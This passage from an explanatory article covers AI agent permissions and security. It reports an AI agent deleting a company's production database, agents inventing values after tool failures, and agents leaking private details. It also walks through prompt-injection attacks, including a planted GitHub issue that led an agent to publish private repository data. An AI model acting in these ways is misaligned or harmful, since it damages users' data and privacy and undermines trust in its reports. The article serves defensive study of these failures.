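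Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they appeared to be lost too. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters for their cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

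Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April, three days after the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre.

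Other customers should not count on the same result. In the Railway support forum thread *Database Recovery*, persone950 asked for help restoring a production database deleted by mistake, and the company's support bot replied that Railway does not recover data lost through users' own actions. In another thread, *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, an employee told a customer that nothing could be recovered after 48 hours.

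### Did Railway's tokens have scopes?

Crane and Railway disagree about how far PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane maintains that Railway's tokens had no scoping by operation, environment or resource, so that every token was in effect an administrator's. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered four levels of access and that the token in question had the broadest. Railway's *Public API*, the company's documentation, describes the same levels as of December 2026:

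| Token | Where it works | Limits on the kind of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | None beyond the user's own rights |
| Workspace | One workspace | None described |
| Project | One environment of one project | None described |
| OAuth | Wherever the user approves | The scopes the user approves |

Railway's list contradicts Crane's claim that no token could be restricted to an environment. A project token for staging should not have been able to delete a production volume. But Crane has a point about restricting tokens to particular operations. PocketOS wanted a token that could only manage domains, and the documentation describes no such option among the tokens a customer creates in the dashboard. If the domains belonged to live services, even a project token would have needed access to production, and it might have been able to delete the volume there.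 Railway's OAuth level does have finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside applications that act for users, and a developer who needs a token for a command-line tool would not naturally look there.

Abdelwahab also concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the "path of least resistance" led to more access than the work required. For example, according to the documentation, a user who selects "No workspace" when creating a token gets one that works in every workspace.

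Railway's API now gives users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, as its dashboard already did. The company also now delays the deletion of backups, and Abdelwahab promised a review of how users choose a token's access. For agents, Railway recommends its remote MCP server, where the user logs in through a browser and selects the workspaces and projects the agent may use. The server issues short-lived tokens that don't have to be stored in a file.

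The delay would probably have prevented PocketOS's lost weekend, but it doesn't change an account token's permissions. An agent can still misuse the tools the MCP server gives it, and if it can also read an old account token on the same computer, it can bypass the server entirely. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

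A popular recommendation after the PocketOS incident is to give every agent its own account, with minimal rights and a live record of its actions. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, who wants this. It would make an investigation easier, but it would not have protected PocketOS if the agent could still read its employer's token, because Railway's API would have accepted that token whichever account the agent was supposed to use.

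### Measurements of excess access

Researchers had found that ordinary automation had very broad permissions before agents were common. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically to test or release code. It found that 99.8% could write to the repository as well as read it. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow this access by default, even those that only responded to a comment, and hardly anyone had changed the setting. GitLab, a competing service, did not let such scripts write to the code unless a developer set this up.

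*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated search of the source code of 2,562 MCP servers for sensitive functions. Network functions appeared in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613.

These numbers don't measure how often servers have more access than they need, because Li and colleagues did not compare what each server could do with what its users needed. A server that searches the web, for example, has to use the network. More worryingly, they observe that a server on the user's own computer typically runs with few restrictions, so one that never opens a file in its normal work could usually do so if an attacker or a new version changed its code.

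The number of tools is another rough indicator. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counts more than 90 tools in GitHub's official server, including one that deletes files and another that deletes the logs of automated runs. It adds that most host applications offered no easy way to restrict an agent to a safe subset of tools.

The best comparison of granted and needed access concerns ordinary cloud programs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, analysed 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small functions on demand. Their method had three steps:

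1. From Amazon's documentation and software, they built a table of the permissions that each kind of request requires.
2. They searched each application's source code for the requests it makes, which gave the permissions it needs.
3. They compared these with the permissions its developer had granted.

On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55, but more than half of the applications had no excess permissions. A minority with very large grants accounts for most of the excess. Developers often create these large grants with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every operation of a given kind. For example, `s3:*` grants all 106 operations of Amazon's file-storage service. About 18.8% of the applications had unneeded permissions that could help an attacker gain further rights.

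Applications with one policy for all their functions had about 96 times the permissions they needed, compared with 3.6 times for those with a separate policy for each function. One task-management program had five functions that each needed a single permission on a database. All five shared a policy with six permissions, so the function that only listed tasks could also delete them.

The search may have missed some requests, in which case the study overstates the number of excess permissions. Its sample, collected in October 2025, covers only public projects that used one popular deployment tool. Still, least privilege is easier to apply to these programs than to agents, because their source code shows in advance which operations they will perform, and many developers nevertheless granted them hundreds of unnecessary permissions.

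### Why excess persists

Often the service doesn't offer a permission narrow enough for the task, as with GitHub's classic tokens and the ones in Railway's dashboard. Even where narrow permissions exist, finding them takes more work than typing a wildcard. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that cloud providers offer hundreds of services with many operations each, and scatter the documentation of which permission each request needs.

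Developers and users also grant access for work they can't yet describe, because there may be nobody available to approve a request later. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, notes that an agent's tasks can run for a long time and need more access rights as new information comes in.

An agent with too little access stops with an error, and someone has to fix it before the work can continue. Unused access produces no error and does no harm on most days, so a developer with a deadline may never notice it. According to Microsoft, the fastest way to create long-term risk is to give an agent an owner's or administrator's role to get a trial running and never reduce its access afterward.

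Narrow access can also break software that follows the rules. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a server the company built to request only the scope each operation needed, as MCP's security guidance recommends. One host that used the server replaced its old scopes with the new ones instead of adding to them. Such a host might gain permission to write but lose permission to read, then regain reading and lose writing, in an endless loop. Under the July 2026 rules, hosts are supposed to keep earlier scopes when they ask for more. That ends the loop, but it also means that a host's token tends to accumulate scopes over a long job, and nothing in the step-up procedure removes them.

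Permissions that once suited a task can later become excessive. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request new scopes when they gain features and keep those scopes after the features are removed. When a cloud provider splits a broad permission into narrower ones, customers who don't update their policies keep the broad one. A provider can also expand access by mistake, without any change by the customer. In December 2021, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, Amazon accidentally let its own support role read the contents of customers' stored files when it meant to allow access only to descriptions of them.

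## Sensors and the power to read

The permission Amazon mistakenly gave its support role only allowed reading. Because reading doesn't change files, it is easy to grant read access freely. But Surapani and colleagues say every read by an agent needs authorization, just like a write. A permission's name can also give little indication of what the data reveals.

### Speech from a motion sensor

A gyroscope measures how fast a phone is turning. In 2014, iPhone and Android apps could read it without special permission. Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly showed in *Gyrophone* (2014) that the gyroscope could also serve as a crude microphone.

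Sound shakes the tiny vibrating mass inside the gyroscope, which slightly changes the readings. Apps could take at most 200 readings a second. That rate captures tones up to 100 hertz directly, and much of human speech lies above that. But higher tones still leave a trace. At a sampling rate of fₛ, a tone of frequency f looks the same as one of frequency

|f − N × fₛ|

for any whole number N. A tone of 280 hertz therefore shows up at 80 hertz. A listener could not understand the resulting recording, but a program can learn which patterns go with which words and speakers.

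To test this, Michalevsky and colleagues used loudspeakers near a phone to play recordings of ten people saying digits, at about the volume of a loud conversation. With a Nexus 4, their best method picked the right speaker half the time, compared with 10% by chance. It recognised only 17% of the digits when it had to work for any speaker, compared with 9% by chance. After training on one person's voice, it recognised 65% of that person's digits. A Galaxy S III gave much worse results, possibly because the phone filtered out the higher frequencies.

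A later paper, *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (2019), points out that the loudspeaker and the phone in the experiment shared a surface, which carried the vibrations. *AccEar* (2022) cites researchers who argue that speech travelling through the air is too weak to affect a phone's motion sensors. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a phone on the same surface as a loudspeaker than about one near an ordinary conversation.

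An optical mouse can pick up speech in a similar way, from the vibrations of a desk (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips*, 2025). A speech recogniser got about 42% to 61% of the recovered speech right. The method needs a fairly thin desk and a nearly still, high-resolution mouse that reports its position 8,000 times a second. Fakih and colleagues call their results an upper bound. Web pages normally receive mouse positions too slowly for the attack, but an installed program, such as a game, can get them at full speed without special permission.

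### What agents infer from permitted data

These attacks required expertise in signal processing, but a language model can draw many other inferences from general knowledge. In April 2025, for example, people found that OpenAI's models could often work out where someone had taken a photo of a dim bar or an ordinary street corner.

In *SensorPersona*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 20 volunteers record 1,580 hours of data on their own phones over up to three months, including sound, motion, location, step counts and battery level. Software turned the signals into short text descriptions, and a language model searched these for patterns that recurred over weeks. It produced a list of each person's habits, preferences and psychological traits for less than a dollar a day. Some volunteers said the list included reasonable descriptions of traits they had not noticed in themselves. All the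 volunteers had consented, and the purpose was to make assistants more helpful, but an assistant with the same permissions could build such a profile for any reason.

Agents can also identify people in data that contains no names. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents pairs of small tables in which one table was anonymised and exactly one person appeared in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, and did not ask the agent to identify anyone. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 still linked the person's two records in 77% of cases, compared with 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

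Each table had only ten rows, so the search was easy. A harder test used 1,000 anonymised viewing histories from Netflix. GPT-5 found the right history 79% of the time when given two of a viewer's film ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates. A method specialists designed for this task managed 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 managed 53%.

An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude's rate on the business questions from 77% to 7%, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 97% to 92%. That is a good tradeoff, but the agent still had access to both tables. A permission system that approves each table separately has no rule about combining them, and Surapani and colleagues list limits on combining data among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

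### What remains after access ends

An administrator can often repair what an agent changed after revoking its write access, but revoking read access only prevents further reading. Data the agent has already read may remain in its context (the text the model receives at each step), in its long-term memory and in logs.

Much of this data goes unused. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents later used only 27% of the text their tools returned, and used nothing from 36% of tool results. The software around the model kept all the returned text in context until the run ended.

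Parkinson and colleagues propose treating a session as if it still held everything it has read. They start from a rule that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things. Suppose an agent reads a salary file at 10:00 and its permission to read the file expires at 10:05. It then reads a public web page, and at 10:10 it asks for permission to send email. Its current permissions no longer include access to salaries, but under the proposal the session still counts as holding sensitive data, so the system refuses the request.

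The session ends only when the system discards the agent's context. The agent cannot start a fresh one, and any agents it creates inherit the restriction. The rule depends on memory and caches disappearing with the context, and it cannot track data the agent has already passed to an unrelated program.

Long-term memory makes that assumption doubtful. Yang and colleagues' system gives each trait a weight of

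n × e^(−t/30)

where n is the number of events that support the trait and t is the number of days since the last one. A trait with 20 supporting events still has a weight of about 7.4 after a month without new evidence, as much as a new trait with seven or eight. If a user switched off the microphone, conclusions drawn from earlier conversations could influence the assistant for weeks.

Agents also pass on private details even when no one is attacking them. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three older models 20 everyday requests that contained personal information. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls included private details that the tool did not need. With explicit privacy instructions, 36% to 76% still did. In one example, a user asks about the weather near a cancer centre, and the agent sends the weather service the centre's name and full address. Once the service has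 stored the address, neither the user nor the agent can delete it.

### Acting on a wrong reading

Because permission checks don't normally cover an agent's reasons for acting, they let through commands based on a wrong reading.

Suppose an agent controls the cooling in a vaccine store, which must stay between 2 and 8 °C. The thermometer sticks at 9 °C. The agent increases the cooling, sees no change in the reading and keeps increasing it until the vaccines freeze. Each command comes from the right agent, goes to the right device and sets a permitted level. Someone who held a warm object against a working thermometer could cause the same result. A digital signature on the readings would not help, because it proves which thermometer sent them, not that they match the air temperature.

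A wrong reading can be worse than no reading. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with the same instructions in *Don't Blindly Trust It* and varied only what their tools returned. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model and task | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions answered by searching | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, questions answered by searching | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
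| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Qwen's search score recovered to 39.1 when misleading results came early and correct ones could follow. A second, independent sensor might help an agent in the same way, but these tests used text and arithmetic with fairly weak models, not physical equipment. A larger comparison, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), found that none of 14 models consistently resisted corrupted results from web search, another model and a code runner. Agents sometimes questioned a result, even mentioned the correct value, and then gave the user the corrupted one without a warning.

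Missing readings cause trouble when nothing marks them as missing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents that received an explicit failure signal reported the failure. Across the instructions tested, agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, mostly when there was no failure signal. Adding one sentence to the instructions to name a failure state cut this rate roughly tenfold. A thermometer that returns "no reading since 09:40" is therefore much safer than one that repeats its last value.

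Even an accurate reading can be out of date by the time the agent acts. A web page, for example, may change while the model is choosing where to click (*Atomicity for Agents*, 2026). *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) describes an agent that reads that a copy of some data has passed its checks and is ready for release. If the copy then fails a new check, releasing it is a mistake. The system could refuse whenever the copy's version number has changed, but adding a harmless note to its audit record also changes that number. A more precise safeguard checks whether the copy is still eligible at the moment of release.

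### When an agent cannot see the result

Most ways of noticing a mistake require read access. In the simulated airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any error message. An agent that can write but not read has little chance of finding such a failure.

A clinic might let its billing assistant read doctors' notes and payment records, both of which are confidential. The assistant needs only the date and fee of each appointment, which it gets from the calendar. If the clinic removes its access to the notes, billing continues as before and the assistant can no longer leak a diagnosis from them.

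Suppose the clinic also removes the assistant's access to payment records. The assistant charges a patient's card, but the connection fails before a reply arrives, so it can't tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may charge the patient twice, and if it doesn't, the bill may go unpaid. Removing access reduces what the assistant can disclose, but it also prevents the assistant from checking whether the first charge succeeded before trying again.

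Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give a procedure for such cases:

1. After an unclear reply, the software around the agent waits and then runs a read-only check for the intended result.
2. If the result is there, the software reports success.
3. If it is definitely absent, the software sends the request again.
4. If the check is inconclusive, perhaps because the records are slow to update, the software waits and checks again, up to a limit.

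Each request also carries an identifier that lets the service recognise and ignore repeats. In simulated tasks, the procedure significantly reduced duplicate actions with little change in the number of tasks completed. Where a service supports these identifiers, the assistant could retry safely without reading anything. It would still need read access to discover that a payment had gone through for the wrong amount.

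Withholding data can also lead an agent to read more. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnosed faults in computer systems. The software around it cut off the ends of long results, so a third of all results were incomplete when they reached the model. In a controlled test that reproduced these cuts, the agent still found the faulty program every time, but it made 28% to 43% more tool calls because it had to reach the answer by other routes. In a harder case with few other clues, it found the cause in none of five runs, compared with three of six when it received the full results. The cuts were accidental, but an administrator who hides a useful field may also cause the agent to search other files for the missing information.

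### Ways to read less

An agent can usually have a narrower view of the data instead of no access at all. The billing assistant, for example, could ask whether a particular charge exists and receive "yes", "no" or "unknown".

| Method | Example | What it costs the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | An appointment's date and fee, without the notes | The agent gets stuck if an unusual case needs a hidden field |
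| Coarser resolution | A city in place of a street address | Enough for a forecast, but not for directions |
| An answer computed near the sensor | "Moving" or "still" in place of raw motion data | The agent cannot check the answer or ask a new question of the data |
| Access on demand | One camera image when the task calls for it | The agent misses whatever happens between images |

Choosing the fields is as difficult as choosing permissions for a task. The agent itself may choose them poorly, since *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) suggests that models may not be able to identify which information they need. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one alternative, AirGapAgent, in which a separate program selects the user data that a task requires and the agent sees only that selection.

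Li and Xu apply the same idea to what an agent sends out. Their program removes unnecessary fields from each tool call and makes others less precise. In tests with three models, it lowered their measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and all the calls remained valid. However, its standard version detected only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

For motion sensors, Michalevsky and colleagues recommend a lower cap on the sampling rate. In 2014 Chrome and Safari already allowed web pages only 20 to 25 gyroscope readings a second, while Firefox on Android allowed 200. A cap alone still lets higher tones reappear at lower frequencies, so filtering them out before sampling is safer. Either measure makes the sensor less useful to an app that must track very fast movements.

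Computing an answer near the sensor protects privacy well if the answer leaves out the sensitive part. A label of "moving" or "still", for example, contains no speech. Yang and colleagues' system also sends sound from the phone, but only when it detects someone talking. This cuts the data from 12.5 to 2.4 megabytes an hour but does little for privacy, because the sound it sends is the conversation.

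Screen access is harder to restrict, because an agent that operates a phone through screenshots needs to see the buttons. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places a filter on the phone. The filter uses the user's request to determine which app, person or item the agent needs to see, then hides other private content in each screenshot before the remote model receives it. For "send a beach photo to Bob", the agent should see Bob and the beach photo, but not the family pictures beside it. If the filter hides something the agent needs, the agent can have it revealed temporarily, and the phone logs the exception.

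Shen and colleagues planted private facts in 28 tasks and measured how much a viewer could infer from the screenshots of successful runs. A filter lowered the weighted leakage score from 0.766 to 0.268. Replacing only sensitive text lowered it just to 0.752, because photos and other images still revealed the facts. On 116 ordinary tasks, the agent completed 64 with the filter and 77 without it.

In earlier experiments described in *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), agents completed fewer tasks even when a privacy filter was supposed to leave all the essential information visible, largely because it misidentified what was private and hid the wrong things. The filter also has to see the whole screen. In *MaskClaw*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that a filter in the cloud may receive the private content before it decides what to hide, so they run theirs on the user's side.

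Microphones and cameras can follow the same pattern, staying off until a task needs them, with a record of each use. This works for an assistant that reads a label when its user holds up a package, but one that listens for a smoke alarm has to keep the microphone on. A small detector on the device could listen instead and report only that the alarm has sounded, but the agent would then depend on the detector being right.

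## When outsiders' text steers an agent's access

The people who wrote what an agent reads can also influence what it does. A stranger who can't log in to a company's systems may still be able to email its agent, and the agent may use its own access to follow the instructions in the email. Security researchers described this problem long before language models existed. They call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer rights can lead it to misuse its own rights.

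### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and could write debugging information to any file the customer named. It also recorded statistics on which programming language features people used in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in that directory.

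Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file to write debugging information to. The compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy finds a problem with each repair he considers. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because customers have good reasons to want output there. It can't refuse every file in SYSX, because some people may have a right to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever SYSX gained another sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging information had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence. To notice the danger then, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

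The compiler had rights from two sources, the customer and the licence. It was supposed to use the customer's rights for the debugging information and the licence for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them. Some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights, and things other than files needed protection too. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

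### Ambient authority

Tymshare's compiler had ambient authority, which is access that applies automatically to whatever a program names, without the program saying which right it is using. Most operating systems still work this way. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the alternative with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

In the first command, the shell (the program that interprets what the user types) passes two file names to `cp`, which opens the files itself. The user might name any file, so `cp` needs the right to read and write everything the user can. In the second, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` the open connections, called file descriptors. Unix still gives `cat` all the user's rights, but a safer system could remove them and the command would still work.

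A file descriptor both identifies a file and gives its holder the right to use it. Such a reference is called a capability. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging information. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't supply one, even if they know the file's name. The compiler doesn't have to check anything, because it never applies its own rights to a file that a customer chose. Systems built on capabilities were usually smaller because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms, although Hardy had worried that they would fill up the computer's storage.

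### Prompt injection as misuse of access

An agent that works with its user's token is in much the same position as the compiler.

| | Tymshare's compiler | An agent with a broad GitHub token |
|---|---|---|
| Its rights | Writing in SYSX | Reading and writing in all the user's repositories |
| Who has fewer rights | A customer | A stranger who can post an issue |
| What that person supplies | The name of the billing file | Text asking for the contents of a private repository |
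| Why the request succeeds | The compiler has a licence | The tool server attaches the user's token |

Capabilities would help here too. If the agent received access only to the issues of one repository, no text in those issues could make it open another repository.

But capabilities solve less of the problem for an agent than they did for the compiler. The compiler treated a file name only as a file name, so nothing a customer typed could change its task. Separate parts of its code wrote the statistics and the debugging information, so it was always clear whose work each part was doing. A language model receives the user's request, the descriptions of its tools and the text of an issue as one sequence. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably judge how much an instruction matters by where it came from.

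Precise rights limit what an agent can use, but they don't prevent outsiders from influencing how the agent uses them. Suppose a user means to let an agent read a private repository and post comments on a public one, and grants it exactly those two capabilities. A stranger's text could still lead the agent to copy the private code into a public comment.

An agent cannot ignore all outside instructions, since even a tool's description is one. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents that take in such instructions to web pages that load code from other sites. Browsers can usually restrict each piece of code according to the address it came from. With agents, it is hard to establish where an instruction came from, and there is no dependable way to confine its effects.

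Current models resist most injections, but not all. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites tests by the security company Gray Swan in which all 13 leading models obeyed at least some of 272,000 attacks, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

The risk also depends on how much the user leaves the agent to decide. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of relying on a fixed set. In its banking tasks, attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the user fully specified the request. This is a problem because people use agents largely to avoid specifying everything.

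Filters that look for suspicious text have not solved the problem. One filter, PIGuard, stopped all the fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and *AutoDojo*'s attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attackers got past twelve defences by adapting to each one, although almost no attacks had reportedly succeeded against most of them before.

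### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on GitHub's MCP server. The company used an account with one public repository and several private ones. It posted an issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user could, with instructions for an agent. The account's owner then asked Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) in the public one. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

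In the attack through the GitHub MCP server, every component worked as designed. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the server could reach the private data because it used the user's account. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't fix the problem by changing the server. By default, the host application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

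A token restricted to the public repository would have protected the private ones. Invariant Labs also proposes that once the agent has used one repository, the software should refuse calls to any other for the rest of the session. This would suit someone who works on one project at a time, but it rules out jobs that involve two. Under either limit, the planted issue could still steer the agent within the public repository, for example to add a flaw to the code there.

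### Two rules about combinations

In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. GitHub's server provided all three by itself. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

An agent can leak data in ways that are easy to overlook, such as loading an image from a web address that contains the data or giving its user such an address to click. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw and observes that the vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who combine tools from different sources have no vendor to do this for them.

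Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on the trifecta. Until someone finds a reliable defence against prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal for sessions starts from the same rule.

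Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives spam containing an instruction to forward the contents of the inbox. To guard against this, the developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, run it without real private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them.

Serious harm is still possible with each pair of properties.

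| Properties | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | An assistant that summarises email but cannot send or change anything | A stranger's message makes the summary false |
| A and C | A research agent that browses the web and fills in forms, without private data | A web page makes it post spam or submit false reports |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes company systems and reads only trusted text | The agent makes a mistake |

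Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. An agent that reads strangers' email and can delete its user's files, but can't send anything out, does not have the lethal trifecta. An injection could still make it delete the files, though not leak them. The Rule of Two covers this case because deleting files counts as changing state.

Willison objected to the Rule of Two in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because Meta's diagram labelled it safe for an agent to process untrusted input and also change state or communicate externally. Meta later relabelled the diagram. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had access to sensitive systems and could change state, but no outsider had steered it. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

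The rule also depends heavily on what counts as "trusted". An assistant that reads only messages from its user's friends is still exposed to outsiders' text if an attacker takes over a friend's account or a friend forwards someone else's message.

Many useful tasks need all three properties. To pay a supplier's invoice, an agent has to read a document from outside, use a company's bank account and transfer money. To fix a bug that a stranger reported in a private program, it has to read the report, read the code and change it. Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For instance, it can research something on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This doesn't help with the invoice, because the payment comes last. A person can approve each payment, but Meta concedes that approval works poorly for agents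 that run in the background.

### Tracking where data came from

Both rules treat a session as a whole, so one piece of spam affects everything the agent does. A finer approach is to label each piece of data with its origin and check the labels before each action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this. So does FIDES, the system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft. (Other defences, such as Progent, check each tool call against a policy for the task.)

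CaMeL and FIDES both build on Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the actions without access to untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The first is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the second is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent derives something new from two sources, *x* and *y*, the result is untrusted if either source is, and its permitted readers are

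readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla.

Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. It allows an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. It allows a call to a tool that sends data if the call meets that same condition or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

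Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails is from a stranger and contains an instruction to send the newest message in the mailbox to the stranger's address.

If an agent tracks labels but uses only one model, all its later decisions count as untrusted once it has read the emails. The system would block the message to the stranger. It would also block the summary, unless the manager was already allowed to read all three emails. FIDES handles the task in three steps:

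1. The planning model asks for the emails. FIDES stores their text and shows the planning model only a placeholder, such as `#read_emails_0`.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise whatever the placeholder stands for. The quarantined model reads the stranger's instruction but can't send anything. FIDES stores the summary under another placeholder and labels it untrusted.
3. The planning model asks to send the second placeholder's contents to the manager. The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient came only from the user's request, so FIDES allows the call.

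The stranger can't redirect the message, but the quarantined model might still follow the stranger's instruction to write an empty or false summary. A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted too, but then the agent could never send a summary of emails from outsiders.

CaMeL would handle the request similarly, but its planning model writes the steps as a Python program. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policies at each tool call.

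Sometimes the right action depends on text that a stranger may have written, as when the user asks the agent to check the emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer "yes" or "no" and pass only that word to the planning model, since one such word is too short to contain an instruction. A policy can then allow the calendar entry, although whoever wrote the email still chooses the meeting's time and guests.

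If the planning model needs more than one word, it can open the whole email, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as untrusted. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that CaMeL doesn't offer this choice, because its plan can't depend on what the tools return.

### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used set of tests for prompt injection, with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Costa and colleagues paired each task with the attacks for its setting and ran the agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o. After removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. When FIDES hid data but did not apply its policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded, and none succeeded when it did both.

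The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted data thus recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where the policies allow many tools to run even after the agent has read untrusted text. Some of FIDES's failures came from GPT-4o confusing the placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

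The perfect security score depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it, so their labels covered every source of attack in the benchmark. A company has no list of every field an attacker could use, and if it wrongly marks one as trusted, FIDES will let an attacker's text in that field reach the planning model.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, repeating each three times. They also tested their own agent, Randori.

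| System | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
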